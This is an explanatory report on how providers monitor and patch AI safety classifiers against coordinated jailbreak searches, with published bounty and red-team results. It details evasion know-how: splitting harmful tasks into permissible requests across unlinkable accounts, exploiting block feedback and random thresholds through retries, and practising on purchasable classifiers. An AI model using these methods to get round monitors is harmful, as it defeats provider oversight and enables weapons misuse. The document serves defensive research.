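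*LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) recommends monitoring a single user's requests for near-copies of ones the system has already refused. The experiment suggests that these near-copies can still be detected when they come from a different account.

Sharing results could make agents' requests more similar. If one agent finds a promising approach and 200 others try variations, their requests will resemble one another more than those of 200 agents working alone. A shared record can also make requests less similar by steering agents away from what others have tried. Results from six people may not apply to a large group of agents, so testers should measure how similar their own agents' requests are with and without a shared record.

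All of these monitors do worse against an attacker who knows how they work and tries to look ordinary, so their detection rates against naive attackers are upper limits.

### Tasks made of permissible requests

An attacker can split some harmful tasks into requests that are each permissible and combine the answers afterwards, so they may not need to get anything past the classifier. Such attacks are hard to interrupt in time even within a single conversation. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) tested monitors that were good at recognising that a conversation contained such an attack but poor at locating the point where it became harmful.

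In *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied how well any monitor could stop these attacks if the provider cannot link the attacker's accounts. They built 91 programming tasks that models refuse when asked to do the whole task. They also collected 11,393 matched harmless requests. These are for the same pieces of code as in the attacks, but nobody combines the answers into a harmful program. They counted a monitor as usable only if it blocked at most 1% of the matched requests and at most 0.5% of unrelated ones.

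A monitor can stop a task by blocking any one necessary piece, so it affects the fewest harmless users by blocking the piece they request least. Suppose there are ten harmless requests for that piece, and the monitor cannot distinguish them from the attacker's. Blocking the piece every time would block all ten. If the provider is willing to block only 2.5 harmless requests on average, it can block the piece a quarter of the time, and the attack succeeds the other three quarters of the time.

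In general, let *B* be the average number of harmless requests the provider is willing to block, and let *D* be the number it would have to block to stop every task. (This *D* is a count of requests and is unrelated to the *D* in the detection time.) If the attacker gets one try at each piece, the lowest success rate that any monitor can guarantee is

$$\max\left\{0,\; 1-\frac{B}{D}\right\}$$

In Sun and colleagues' data, *D* was 1,998, about 17.5% of the matched requests. With the 1% limit, the provider can block about 114 of those 1,998, so the attacker still succeeds about 94% of the time.

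The provider can do much better if harmless users are recognisable. If the same established group of accounts keeps requesting a certain piece, the provider can serve that group and block a newcomer who requests it. In the most favourable arrangement Sun and colleagues tried, this stopped every attack and blocked only about 0.8% of the matched requests.

Retries remove this advantage. After a block, the attacker can reword the request and send it from another new account, which gives it another chance to get the piece. With the 1% limit and the same favourable arrangement, the attacker's success rate is 37% with two tries per piece and 92% with 16. The attacker also learns from each response what gets through, while the provider never finds out whether the request it blocked was harmful. In simulations, an attacker that learned only from whether requests were blocked had a median success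 rate of 99.4%, compared with 47.2% for one that never changed its approach.

Real monitors did worse than these theoretical limits. None of the ten policies that Sun and colleagues tested stayed within both limits while stopping a useful share of attacks. The best policy within the limits let about 98% of attacks succeed on the first try. An adaptation of Brown and colleagues' clustering monitor stopped no attacks when set to stay within the limits. The monitor had succeeded in earlier work, but this test had stricter limits and used harmless requests that asked for exactly the same things as the attacks.

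Hardly any harmless users ask for weapons instructions in disguise, so a provider that could recognise such requests could block them all with little effect on harmless users, and *D* would be close to zero. Recognising these requests is difficult, but the theory assumes that the ideal monitor does it perfectly. The pessimistic result is therefore more relevant to requests inside a safety margin, where many biologists may want the same answers as an attacker. It does not show that cross-account monitoring fails against a search for a breach.

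### What linkage adds

Sun and colleagues also considered a hypothetical monitor with complete data on which answers end up with the same person. It stops every attack without blocking any harmless requests. No provider has all of this information, but payment, device and network data can supply part of it.

Linking accounts can turn flags that mean little individually into strong evidence. At 20 requests a day and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, a harmless account has about a 13% chance of getting at least one flag in a week. If ten harmless accounts shared a payment card and their flags were independent, the chance of all ten being flagged in the same week would be about one in 700 million. The flags would not be independent if the card belonged to a university's biology department, so a reviewer would have to rule out such explanations before banning anyone.

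Identifying some of a network's accounts can also help find the rest. When Khilar gave a monitor 30% of a campaign's accounts as a starting point, it found 96–100% of all the accounts by looking for others that acted together with them. For the funded group, a payment trail to 90 accounts might expose nearly all 300. The real figure would probably be lower, because the monitor was given the campaign's size and used thresholds chosen using the correct answers.

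Requests can also reveal links between accounts. Khilar notes that Anthropic connected the accounts in its largest reported copying campaign, which it attributed to Alibaba, because they all used the same fixed prompt.

If the requests and account data are inconclusive, the provider can run an experiment. Khilar proposes slowing down a suspicious group of accounts in randomly chosen periods and checking whether their work moves to other accounts. Because the periods are random, ordinary changes in traffic should not coincide with them. In simulations, this test detected every campaign that reassigned the delayed work, but it also flagged 82–98% of harmless teams that had a backup system. A test with twelve weekly periods takes about three months, and any legitimate customers in the group would have slower service for part of that time.

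Linking accounts can also limit an attacker's retries. In Sun and colleagues' results, the attacker can use a fresh, unlinkable identity for every try. If each identity costs money and a ban on one leads the provider to others, the attacker runs out of tries sooner. Brown and colleagues suggest that providers make disposable identities harder to obtain, for example with stronger payment checks, so that monitors can follow a user's history.

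### The privacy cost of keeping traffic

To compare accounts, a provider has to collect and analyse the requests of people who have done nothing wrong. Khilar warns that pooling everyone's requests into one statistic can create side channels, indirect ways for private information to leak. False alarms also reduce privacy, because staff may read the flagged conversations. A monitor that flags 1.5% of harmless conversations would flag 15,000 a day at a provider that handles a million.

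A short retention period protects users but limits what the monitor can find. In the slow-search example, the alarm comes after about 37 days. With a 30-day limit like the one for Claude Fable 5, the provider would already have deleted the first week of the attacker's requests. It could still ban the accounts it identified, but it would have less evidence about how the search began and which other accounts took part.

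A provider can collect some of the evidence without keeping conversations. Daily flag counts contain no text, and a provider can store them for years. Khilar's monitors set their thresholds using data from at least eight past weeks, but the provider could keep the weekly scores and delete the requests behind them. Reviewers do need the text to distinguish an attack campaign from students working to a homework deadline. As a compromise, the provider could keep only flagged requests for longer. These are about 0.1% of traffic in the example, although they would include a disproportionate share of sensitive questions from doctors and biologists.

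Some traffic leaves no text to review, such as requests from Fable 5.1 customers with no data retention. A provider might still count flags from these accounts as they occur, but it could not later compare their requests with those from other accounts. A tester should find out how much traffic the monitor cannot review and whether an attacker could buy or steal access to such an account.

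## Slowing the search: less feedback, secret checks and fast repair

In the slow search described above, cross-account monitoring takes about 37 days to raise an alarm, and the attackers keep learning until then. A provider can slow them down by revealing less about each decision and by making its checks harder to predict. If they find a breach anyway, the damage depends on how soon the provider notices it and repairs the classifier.

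### What a block gives away

Attackers learn from every visible block that a request failed, and the guessing game showed how useful a series of yes-or-no answers can be to a group that shares them. Many systems reveal more. An attacker who sees the notice shown to Claude Fable 5 users can tell that a classifier stopped the request, rather than the assistant's own training. Attackers can also learn from the timing, because a block before the first word points to the input classifier and a block in mid-sentence points to the output classifier.

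A provider can hide which safeguard caused a refusal by giving every refusal the same wording and delay. The attacker still sees that no useful answer arrived. To hide that too, the provider has to let the answer through, record the flag silently and act later.

| Response to a flag | What the attacker learns | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Block with a notice | This request failed because of a classifier | The attacker can adjust at once |
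| Uniform refusal | This request failed | Harmless users don't know what to change |
| Silent flag, ban days later | The classifier flagged something on this account | The answers have already gone out |
| Silent flag, review only | Nothing | The answers have gone out and the account stays open |

Delaying a ban makes sense only if the attackers can't tell which requests were flagged. If the system visibly blocks every flagged request, they already know which ones failed, and the delay just lets them send more, as slow enforcement did in the earlier example. If the system flags requests without revealing it, a one-week delay with a cap of 1,000 requests a day leaves up to 7,000 requests that could have caused the ban. A group that shares results can still gradually narrow down the cause by comparing its banned and surviving accounts, but this takes time and uses up accounts.

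The provider cannot recall an answer it has released, so silent flags suit requests for which a single answer does little harm. The provider can also combine blocking with silent flags. With the invented figures used earlier to explain thresholds, it could block requests scoring above 0.9 and silently review those scoring between 0.5 and 0.9. Each day, 15 harmful and about 4,500 harmless requests would go to review. The attackers would not learn that the classifier had flagged the 15 harmful requests, but they would get answers to them. At two minutes per request, the review would take about 150 hours a day.

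Giving less feedback also hurts harmless users. A biologist who gets a vague refusal instead of a notice may conclude that the assistant can't help, when she could have reworded the question or applied for wider access. If Anthropic dropped its notice and let the weaker model answer, customers would get worse answers without knowing why. In *Adaptively Robust LLM Monitoring via Activation Watermarking*, Aremu, Ognev and colleagues (2026) propose a silent monitor but warn that hidden detection can become opaque surveillance and enforce rules that users might want to contest. One compromise would be to explain blocks only to customers who have passed an identity check, since an attacker would struggle to get thousands of such accounts.

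### Why repeated tries wear down randomness

If attackers must get some feedback, the provider can try to make it unreliable. Yang (2018), in *Using Randomness to Improve Robustness of Machine-Learning Models Against Evasion Attacks*, argued for doing this with spam filters and intrusion detectors, whose attackers guess which features the model relies on and remove them. Yang added randomness to both the training and the use of the model, and reported better robustness.

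The simplest version for a safety classifier is a random threshold. Suppose a system that normally blocks any request scoring above 0.5 instead draws a new threshold between 0.4 and 0.6 for each request. A request that scores 0.55 is then blocked three quarters of the time instead of every time, and an attacker who sends it ten times has a 94% chance of getting it through at least once. As in the earlier breach formula, the chance that every try fails shrinks towards zero as the attacker keeps trying.

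Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, call this the Nag Factor, after children who ask for something until their parents give in. They tested an image classifier that adds random noise to several copies of a picture and takes a majority vote, and compared it with a version that used the same noise every time. In every setting they tried, the random version was less robust against an attacker who simply resubmitted the same picture.

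Random thresholds are a bigger problem when attackers can average the results of repeated tries. With a fixed threshold of 0.5, requests that score 0.52 and 0.58 both fail every time, and the attacker can't tell which is closer to succeeding. With the random threshold, the first gets through 40% of the time and the second 10%. After 100 tries of each, these percentages are typically off by only three to five points, so the attacker can easily see the difference and use the pass rates to roughly gauge the scores. A group with many accounts can divide up the tries so that no account repeats a request, although a monitor that clusters similar requests across accounts might notice them.

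A provider can prevent this by calculating the threshold from the text of the request and a secret key, so that the same request always gets the same result. Rewording the request would still produce a new threshold. Fixing the randomness also makes some systems less robust. Of the three image defences that Lucas and colleagues studied, two were about as robust with fixed noise as with fresh noise. In the third, accuracy under attack fell from 88% to 67% with a single noise pattern, but alternating between three patterns restored it. Those attackers had full access to the image classifier, so the percentages are weak evidence about text classifiers.

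Rotating between classifiers has the same weakness if the system picks one at random for each request, because a request that gets past only one of three will succeed after three tries on average. Switching every week limits how long a breach lasts, but an attacker can exploit it heavily during that week and try it again when the same classifier returns.

### A monitor with a secret key

Activation watermarking, the method of Aremu and colleagues, uses a secret that repeated tries do not reveal, provided that the attacker never sees the monitor's decisions. As a language model writes, it computes a long list of numbers for each token, called a hidden state. The provider uses a secret key to pick a random direction in the space of these numbers. It then fine-tunes the model so that its hidden states point in this direction when it writes a harmful answer and in the opposite direction when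 it writes a harmless one. For a hidden state *h* and secret direction *w*, the monitor calculates

$$c=\frac{h\cdot w}{\lVert h\rVert\,\lVert w\rVert}$$

which is 1 if they point the same way and −1 if they point in opposite ways. It averages *c* over the answer, with more weight on later tokens, and raises an alarm if the average is above a threshold.

Attackers may know all of this except the key. They can build a copy with another key and practise against it, but they should learn little about the real monitor from beating the copy, because two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are almost perpendicular.

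Aremu and colleagues tested the method on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and set the monitors to flag 1% of harmless answers. An automated attacker that had practised on a substitute monitor evaded the watermark in 37% of its harmful answers and three monitors without keys in 79–93%. Practising against four keys at once did not help. Only 16 of 1,000 attempts got past all four, and six of those also got past a fifth monitor with an unknown key, which is about the same as the earlier 37%.

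However, when the attacker ignored the monitor, the same type of attack evaded the watermark in 68% of its harmful answers. Practising against the wrong key had made the attacker worse, so a sensible attacker would skip that practice. The watermark did only slightly better than the best monitor without a key, which missed 75% of the same attacks. Against three other kinds of attack that ignored the monitor, the watermark missed 34–67%, and a monitor without a key did better on one of them.

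The watermark also lowered the model's scores on most standard tests, by up to 2.2 percentage points, and changing the key would mean fine-tuning the model again. A provider that handles a million harmless answers a day would get 10,000 false alarms.

Aremu and colleagues neither test nor make claims about attackers who can query the monitor. If the provider used the watermark to block answers, every block would reveal one of the monitor's decisions. The provider therefore has to keep those decisions secret, so some harmful answers will go out before anyone reviews them. An attacker who needs many answers gives the monitor more chances to catch one. If the monitor misses 68% of harmful answers and the misses are independent, it will miss all of ten harmful answers only about 2% of the time. The misses are probably not independent, because Aremu and colleagues suspect that some answers leave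 only a weak trace under any key.

### Noticing that the traffic has changed

A provider can also watch for changes in the classifier's scores without deciding whether any single request is harmful. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, compares the most recent 100 or 200 scores with an earlier sample of scores for harmless requests. For each possible score *x*, the method calculates the share of recent scores at or below *x* and the same share in the reference sample. The test statistic is the largest gap between them:

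$$D=\max_x \left|F_{\text{recent}}(x)-F_{\text{reference}}(x)\right|$$

An alarm sounds when *D* exceeds a threshold set on harmless traffic. (This *D* is a gap between two distributions and is unrelated to the quantities called *D* earlier.)

Leong ran 800 tests with four classifiers and five kinds of change, such as paraphrased harmful requests and mixed languages. Each test had 500 harmless requests followed by 300 changed ones, most of them harmful. The monitor raised a correct alarm in 86.8% of the tests, after about 40 changed requests on average with the shorter window. It never missed a change entirely. The other 13.2% counted as failures because the monitor raised an alarm before the change or on harmless comparison traffic.

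Real traffic would be much harder to monitor, because an attacker's requests are only a small part of it. In a simulation where only some requests changed, at least 20% of them had to change for this monitor to detect the shift 80% of the time. Another method, which adds up small deviations over time, could detect a change in 4% of requests, but it took about 930 requests to do so. Even the three-day search in the earlier example makes up only about 1% of all requests, so a provider would have to apply such a monitor to a narrower stream, such as requests about one dangerous topic.

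Harmless traffic also triggered more false alarms when it included computer code, creative writing and long conversations, with the false-alarm rate rising from 4.3% to 23.4%. The rate fell to 2.6% after Leong reset the threshold using representative traffic.

The most serious failure was that monitoring missed successful attacks. Leong took 22 requests that an automated method had altered until one classifier scored them as safe, and monitored that classifier's scores. The monitor missed the requests in 38 of 40 runs, because scores that look safe do not shift the distribution towards harm. A coordinated search ends with this kind of request, so a provider cannot rely on a classifier's own scores to detect successful attacks against it.

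A second classifier can help if the attacker has not targeted it. Among 49 requests that an attack had led one classifier to score as safe, a large disagreement with a second classifier exposed 37, and the best choice of second classifier exposed 46. But when an attacker with full access to two similar classifiers targeted both, six of the 13 requests that they had originally scored as harmful got past both. The second classifier's decisions therefore need to stay hidden, like the watermark's.

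Leong also found that a monitor can stop working without anyone noticing. When limited to 16 tokens of output, three reasoning models used as monitors ran out before giving a verdict and returned no valid score in 100 tries each. Software that replaces a missing score with a default value would hide the fault, so a tester should count empty results as failures. These results come from a single-author preprint whose current version makes nineteen corrections to the previous one, and several experiments were far smaller than planned.

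### Exposure before repair

Once attackers have a working method, its use until the repair can be estimated as

$$\text{exposure}=u\,(T_{\text{detect}}+T_{\text{patch}})$$

where *u* is the number of harmful uses per day, and the two times are the days until the provider detects the method and the further days until it patches the classifier. The table compares a jailbreak that one group keeps to itself with one that a thousand people share, each using it five times a day. All the inputs are invented.

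| | Private group | A thousand users |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful uses per day | 20 | 5,000 |
| Days to detect | 60 | 2 |
| Days to patch | 5 | 5 |
| Exposure | 1,300 uses | 35,000 uses |
| Exposure if patching takes 1 day | 1,220 uses | 15,000 uses |
| Exposure if detection takes half as long | 700 uses | 30,000 uses |

The shared method is easy to detect because somebody will post it publicly or report it, so most of the exposure comes while the provider is patching it. Patching in one day instead of five cuts total exposure by more than half. For the private group, the same change reduces exposure by only 6%, while halving the detection time reduces it by almost half.

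The formula treats all uses as equally harmful and assumes that attackers always want more. If the private group needs only 200 answers, it has them after ten days, and a provider that detects the method on day 60 is too late to stop it. A group of automated agents with a universal jailbreak could collect 200 answers within minutes, so the provider would have to detect their search for the jailbreak before it succeeds.

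A provider can also bring *u* down to zero by switching the model off, which prevents misuse but also blocks legitimate use. The suspension of Fable 5 did this for 19 days, and UC Today's *Anthropic Restores Fable 5 and Mythos* reports that ending it required a classifier trained to detect the reported bypass. Less drastically, a provider can use a stricter threshold for the affected topic until the patch is ready.

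### Paying people to report what they find

Bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws, can help developers detect breaches sooner. Anthropic opened one for cybersecurity jailbreaks on the reporting platform HackerOne after Fable 5's return, according to El lado del mal's *Anthropic Cyber Jailbreak Bug Bounty & Severity Framework* (2026). The same article says that OpenAI's bounty program for ChatGPT did not yet accept jailbreaks in July. OpenAI has since decided to raise its rewards for security researchers, as Hale (2026) reports in *Traditional cyber defenses alone are no longer sufficient*, but higher rewards speed up detection only for the kinds of breaches a program covers.

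A group that wants to keep its method for itself will not report it for a bounty. A bounty helps against such a group only if an honest researcher finds the same method or a similar one, so the provider should want bounty hunters to search as attackers would, including with automated agents.

Developers also have to fix the bypasses that people report. According to iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026), a security researcher says that bypasses of Anthropic's safeguards he described in July still work and that the company does not answer emails about them. His complaint is unconfirmed, and it does not establish that the bypasses produce anything harmful. A tester can check the repair process by submitting a known breach through the public channel and timing the fix.

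### Whether a patch stops the next variant

The idea of relying on quick repair comes from *Rapid Response* by Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024). They noted that attackers had publicly broken some of the best defences within hours of release, and proposed that developers prepare to block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples.

The researchers tested this with six kinds of jailbreak against three language models, each with a classifier on its input. The defender saw one successful example of each kind. A language model then wrote about 1,000 variations on each example, aimed at other harmful requests, a step the researchers call "proliferation". They retrained the classifier on these variations together with harmless messages.

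After this repair, new attempts of the same kinds succeeded less than 1/240 as often as before. To imitate attackers who adapt, the researchers also tried modified versions that the defender had not seen, and these succeeded less than 1/15 as often. Much of the improvement came from proliferation. Without it, the retrained classifier let through an average of 12% of attacks across both sets, compared with about 1.3% with all the variations. Another method, which had a language model write text-matching rules, worked almost as well on the original attacks but much worse on the modified ones.

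Cutting the attack success rate to 1/15 of its earlier level may not stop a persistent group. If a modified attack worked 30% of the time before the patch and 2% afterwards, about 35 independent tries would give an attacker an even chance of success. The experiment gave the defender a successful example of every attack, which assumes that the provider has already detected the breach. Peng and colleagues say that quick repair may not be enough where a single harmful answer can do great damage, and that attackers who know the repair method might design attacks around it.

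*JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) studied repair over a longer period, using 3,900 jailbreak attempts and 19,650 harmless requests dated from February to December 2023. A classifier trained on the first month and never updated missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later. The researchers also retrained the classifier every week on new requests, using its own decisions as labels. With the false-positive rate held at 0.1%, this cut the share of missed jailbreaks from 4% to 0.3%, which was about as good as retraining with human labels for every request.

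The method worked because the jailbreaks changed slowly. It fails on completely new ones, since the classifier labels an attack it misses as harmless and then trains on that mistake. To find new attacks, Piet and colleagues built a second system that tests whether a suspicious text also makes a model answer other harmful questions. This system had more false positives and missed 4.1% of successful jailbreaks, but it caught some that the retrained classifier did not. People wrote the attacks in their data in 2023, and the researchers assumed that attackers do not adapt to the classifier. Agents that share results could change their methods much faster than once a week.

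Sometimes retraining is not enough and the developer has to change the design. Cunningham and colleagues replaced Anthropic's older pair of classifiers with the exchange classifier after testers found two general ways past the old system. Testers then found about half as many serious vulnerabilities per query, while the refusal rate on harmless chats was the same for both systems. This drop could be due to chance, because testers found only two serious vulnerabilities in 226,000 queries to the new system, and a system no better than the old one would have had two or fewer about one time in five.

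Patches can also make a classifier block more harmless requests. In Peng and colleagues' tests, every repair method raised refusals of harmless messages. Retraining raised them least, partly because the researchers reset the threshold to keep the refusal rate steady, and perhaps partly because the training data included harmless messages from the same collection as the test. Anthropic's patch for the Amazon technique also blocked more harmless coding work. If each patch added only 0.01 percentage points to a false-positive rate of 0.05%, twenty patches would raise it fivefold, to 0.25%. After each patch, a tester should therefore rerun the new attack, modified versions of it, the older attacks and a fixed set of harmless requests.

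## What published tests have measured

Outsiders have attacked Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers several times, first by hand and later with automated tools. The published results are useful only alongside the test conditions, because a bounty hunter working alone tests a classifier very differently from an automated search with no risk of a ban.

### People working for prizes in 2025

In the first large test, Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack the prototype version, which refused too many harmless requests to be a product. Anthropic counts 183 active participants over two months. Each could earn up to $15,000 for finding one jailbreak that got answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The researchers estimated from usage logs that participants spent about 4,720 hours on the attacks (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417),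 so the often-quoted "over 3,000 hours" is a cautious figure.

Nobody got all ten answers with even half the detail an unguarded model gives. Under a stricter standard, which required similar detail to the unguarded model's, nobody got more than six. One report seemed to show a success, but the researchers traced it to the software error that let text through after a flag.

In February 2025, Anthropic opened a guarded model to the public for a week, with eight levels that each posed a question about chemical weapons. The 339 participants held more than 300,000 chats and spent about 3,700 hours on the test. Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged one of their methods to be a universal jailbreak, another to be borderline because it needed considerable changes for some questions, and the other two not to be universal.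 The four received $55,000 in total.

To a coordinated group, these distinctions would matter little, since all four participants had detailed answers to all eight questions.

The demonstration was easier than a real attack in two ways. An automated grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, while a real attacker would have to follow the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although in normal use it could have investigated people who kept triggering flags and retrained the classifiers on what they found. But the main prizes went to whoever succeeded first, which gave participants a reason to keep their discoveries to themselves.

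The total of 3,700 hours also makes the search sound deeper than it was, since each person averaged only about 11 hours and 900 chats. In later tests of similar systems, successful attackers typically reported about 30 hours of work, so many participants in the demonstration may have stopped long before they had a realistic chance, and loss of interest would not stop automated agents that early.

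### Breach counts in 2026

Cunningham and colleagues ran similar tests on four generations of classifier. Attackers had API access, eight target questions and a maximum bounty of $25,000 to $35,000, depending on the campaign. Each question had a rubric listing the details used for grading. The pass mark was half the unguarded model's score, as in 2025, and the later campaigns added a 5% bonus for each answer that reached three quarters of that score.

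The main result is the number of "high-risk vulnerabilities", meaning attacks that got passing answers to at least six of the eight questions. Cunningham and colleagues mostly reserve "universal" for attacks that got passing answers to all eight, although a footnote in their paper defines it as a majority of the questions. A universal jailbreak only needs to work on most of the questions in a domain, so all the vulnerabilities in the table below qualify.

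| System | Queries | Attacks that answered at least six questions | Attacks that answered all eight | Queries per find | Range consistent with the count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older pair of classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 53,000 | 31,000 to 100,000 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 113,000 | 31,000 to 930,000 |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 569,000 | 5 | None at full detail | 114,000 | 49,000 to 350,000 |
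| Probe and classifier (January 2026) | 198,000 | 1 | None | 198,000 | 36,000 to 7.8 million |

The last column gives 95% confidence intervals, calculated assuming that finds occur at random at a constant rate. The intervals overlap, so the ranking of the four systems is uncertain. Even if the newest system were no better than the oldest, there would be about a one in nine chance that attackers made at most one find in 198,000 queries. The three newer systems together had eight finds in 993,000 queries, which is better evidence that the redesign helped.

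However, the systems in these campaigns guarded different Claude models, and Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions before the last two campaigns. It also raised the top bounty and gave attackers sample questions with their rubrics, which should have made attacks easier. The newer classifiers may therefore have improved more than the counts suggest.

The best result was one universal jailbreak per 198,000 queries. At that rate, the funded group would expect to find about four with its 800,000 requests, if its agents were as skilled as the bounty hunters and nobody banned them. The confidence interval puts the expected number anywhere from 0.1 to 22. A test of this size cannot distinguish a classifier that would probably hold against the group from one that would fail repeatedly.

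The skill of the attackers may matter more than the number of queries. Bounty hunters sent 569,000 queries to the system with two classifiers in sequence without finding a method that answered all the questions in full detail. Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that experts outside the bounty program did find universal jailbreaks for that system, though they needed substantial effort and automated tools.

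A breach can also be less useful to an attacker than the count implies. Cunningham and colleagues measured how well Claude Opus 4 could still reason under two attacks of the kinds that had worked on the older classifiers. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, its accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one attack and 49% under the other. Someone using either method would get many wrong answers and might not recognise them. But the loss of accuracy depends on the attack, so a group with several working methods could choose the one that reduces it least.

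### What an automated search achieved

In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported that an automated search had found universal jailbreaks against two deployed classifiers. The search's only feedback was whether the classifier flagged each request. It took about 660,000 queries and cost about $330 for Anthropic's classifier, and took about 800,000 queries and cost about $210 for OpenAI's input classifier for GPT-5.

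At the 2025 demonstration's pace of about 80 chats an hour, a person would need more than 8,000 hours to send 660,000 queries. The automated search was not obviously more efficient per query, since the bounty hunters had made 13 finds in 695,000 queries to Anthropic's older system. The main change was the price, as a few hundred dollars bought about as many queries as a whole bounty campaign. A single search could also use the results of all its earlier queries.

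The two prices leave out most of what an outside attacker would pay. The institute's accounts drew many flags but were exempt from bans, so it never had to replace any of them.

The prices also exclude months of research by specialists. A researcher at a leading AI company needed several weeks to reproduce the attack, even with the institute's help. The institute withheld the code, the resulting jailbreaks and some details to make the attack harder to copy. This difficulty is a real obstacle for novices, but only as long as nobody releases a working tool.

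On biology questions that the search had not used, answers from Anthropic's system scored an average of 25.5% on the rubric, up from zero, and 68% with additional prompting. The average against OpenAI's classifier was 75.6%. Anthropic confirmed that the result would have met its bounty program's standard for a universal jailbreak. According to the institute, however, Anthropic designed the classifiers to resist attackers with less skill, less time and smaller query budgets than those in this test.

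Both companies have since added mitigations aimed at this attack, so the reported costs may no longer apply to their current systems. The institute gives no figures for how much the mitigations help. It doubts that better classifiers alone will be enough, so it recommends cross-account monitoring. The test accounts were exempt from enforcement, so the experiment cannot show how early such monitoring would have stopped the search.

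Other automated tests have spread a large number of attempts over many requests. *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* used four families of attack on 7,826 harmful requests and generated hundreds of thousands of attempts, or between 25 and 130 per request for the two models together. Such a test covers many subjects, but an attack on a request that fails 100 times can still succeed after thousands of attempts. A coordinated group that needs only a few answers would concentrate its attempts on those few requests.

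### The same search against fast and slow judges

*Same Attack, Different Judge* (Li, Huang and colleagues, October 2026) tested several classifiers against the same attacks. They included Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities for questions its customer has set in advance, and general-purpose language models instructed to judge requests. Jev decides in about 0.7 seconds, while the language models take 4 to 24 seconds. Without an attack, Jev and GPT-6 Astra each caught 79 of 100 harmful requests.

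The researchers then ran an adaptive search, which uses the result of each query to choose the next. For each judge, they took the 50 harmful requests it had blocked by the smallest margin and allowed at most eight queries per request. The search got 5 of the 50 past Jev and 11 of the 50 past Astra. If the two judges were equally resistant, a gap at least this large would appear by chance about one time in six.

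When the search received only the final decisions, without the probabilities, it succeeded on 4 requests against Jev and 14 against Astra. Chance alone would produce a gap that large less than one time in 50. But Li and colleagues acknowledge that Jev had an advantage, because the search drew mainly on material already known to work against language models. Hiding the probabilities made little difference to the success rate, although successful searches against Jev needed a median of six queries without them, instead of four.

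Some of the successes against Astra may have been luck. When the researchers sent the same requests again without any attack, Astra changed its decision 7.5% of the time and Jev 1%. Requests close to the threshold probably change most often, and an attacker with eight tries can benefit from these changes without finding a real weakness. A control that repeated each request eight times without an attack would have measured this effect.

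Jev also flagged 27% of harmless requests, compared with 15% for Astra and 9–17% across all the language-model judges. These requests were chosen to resemble harmful ones, so the percentages are a poor guide to how often the judges would flag ordinary traffic. Jev's higher rate complicates the comparison, because a stricter judge is usually harder to get past. To compare the designs fairly, a tester would first set the thresholds so that both judges had the same false-positive rate.

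Classifiers that are cheap and fast to run are also cheap and fast to attack. The search took about 200 seconds and cost five cents against Jev, and took about 1,600 seconds against Astra. This difference in speed matters most to an attacker working alone, since eight agents searching Astra in parallel could finish as quickly as one searching Jev. A group of any size still has to pay for its queries, but the price here is low. If the five-cent search used all 400 of its permitted queries, 660,000 queries would cost about $80 at the same rate.

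If anyone can buy a classifier, attackers can open their own account with its vendor, practise there, and approach the guarded assistant only when they have an attack that works. The assistant's provider could then see a handful of requests instead of hundreds of thousands, and its bans and cross-account monitoring would have had nothing to act on during the search. A test of a purchased classifier should therefore count the practice queries separately and assume that the assistant's provider sees none of them. Attackers can practise on Anthropic's classifiers, by contrast, only through accounts that Anthropic controls.

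### Why fixed prompt sets overstate robustness

Many evaluations send a fixed set of known jailbreaks instead of searching for new ones. In 2025, Anthropic generated 10,000 such prompts and found that its classifiers cut their success rate from 86% to 4.4%. This is a quick way to compare two versions of a classifier, but the prompts cannot change in response to a block. The test therefore did not measure whether a person who adapted could find a universal jailbreak, and someone found one within days of publication.

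Repeated use makes the problem worse, because if developers keep adjusting a classifier until it does well on the same prompts, its score improves faster than its resistance to new attacks. Cunningham and colleagues warn of this and recommend regular tests by people. Their own comparison of probes and classifiers used about 7,000 recorded exchanges and, as a good precaution, included only attackers whose work had never been in the training data. But they chose the weights for combining two classifiers using the same exchanges they used to report the results. This favours the combinations, although the best one did almost as well with equal weights.

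Fixed sets of harmless prompts can also give a misleading estimate of how often a detector raises false alarms. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) studied four detectors that look for jailbreaks in a language model's internal signals, using four open models and twelve families of attack. They set each detector's threshold to flag 5% of a curated collection of harmless instructions. One detector then flagged between 12% and 27% of messages from real users, depending on the model.

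At those thresholds, the same detector caught 97% of attacks on one model and 93% on another, but a provider would have to accept several times as many false alarms as the 5% false-positive rate a reader would assume. Resetting the threshold on real messages reduces the false alarms, but the detector then mostly misses some attack families. This happened in some cases even where the AUC was high, because the AUC averages over all possible thresholds, including ones that no provider could use.

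Averages over attack families hide the same weakness. Suppose a classifier catches 99% of eleven kinds of attack and 10% of a twelfth. Its average is about 92%, but agents that share results will soon all use the twelfth, so the lowest rate is the relevant one for a coordinated search. Tehabsim and colleagues also found that changing a detector's reference examples to cover one family better could make the detector worse at catching others.

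A large collection of prompts can also contain few distinct requests. In one of the twelve families, all 850 prompts contained the same harmful request in different disguises. Tehabsim and colleagues replaced that request with 850 different ones. Without that change, the prompts would have tested only one request and provided no information about easier or harder ones.

Sometimes the tools used in a test refuse to handle the harmful material. Li and colleagues had a language model translate their requests, and in the first run it silently refused 43% of them. In that run, one judge, Jev, appeared to let through 8% of the translated attacks, compared with 23–38% for the other judges. The gap disappeared once every request had a translation. In Anthropic's public demonstration, the automated grader refused to grade about 1% of submissions overall and 10% for one question. Regrading would have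 changed the outcome of only 0.26% of submissions.

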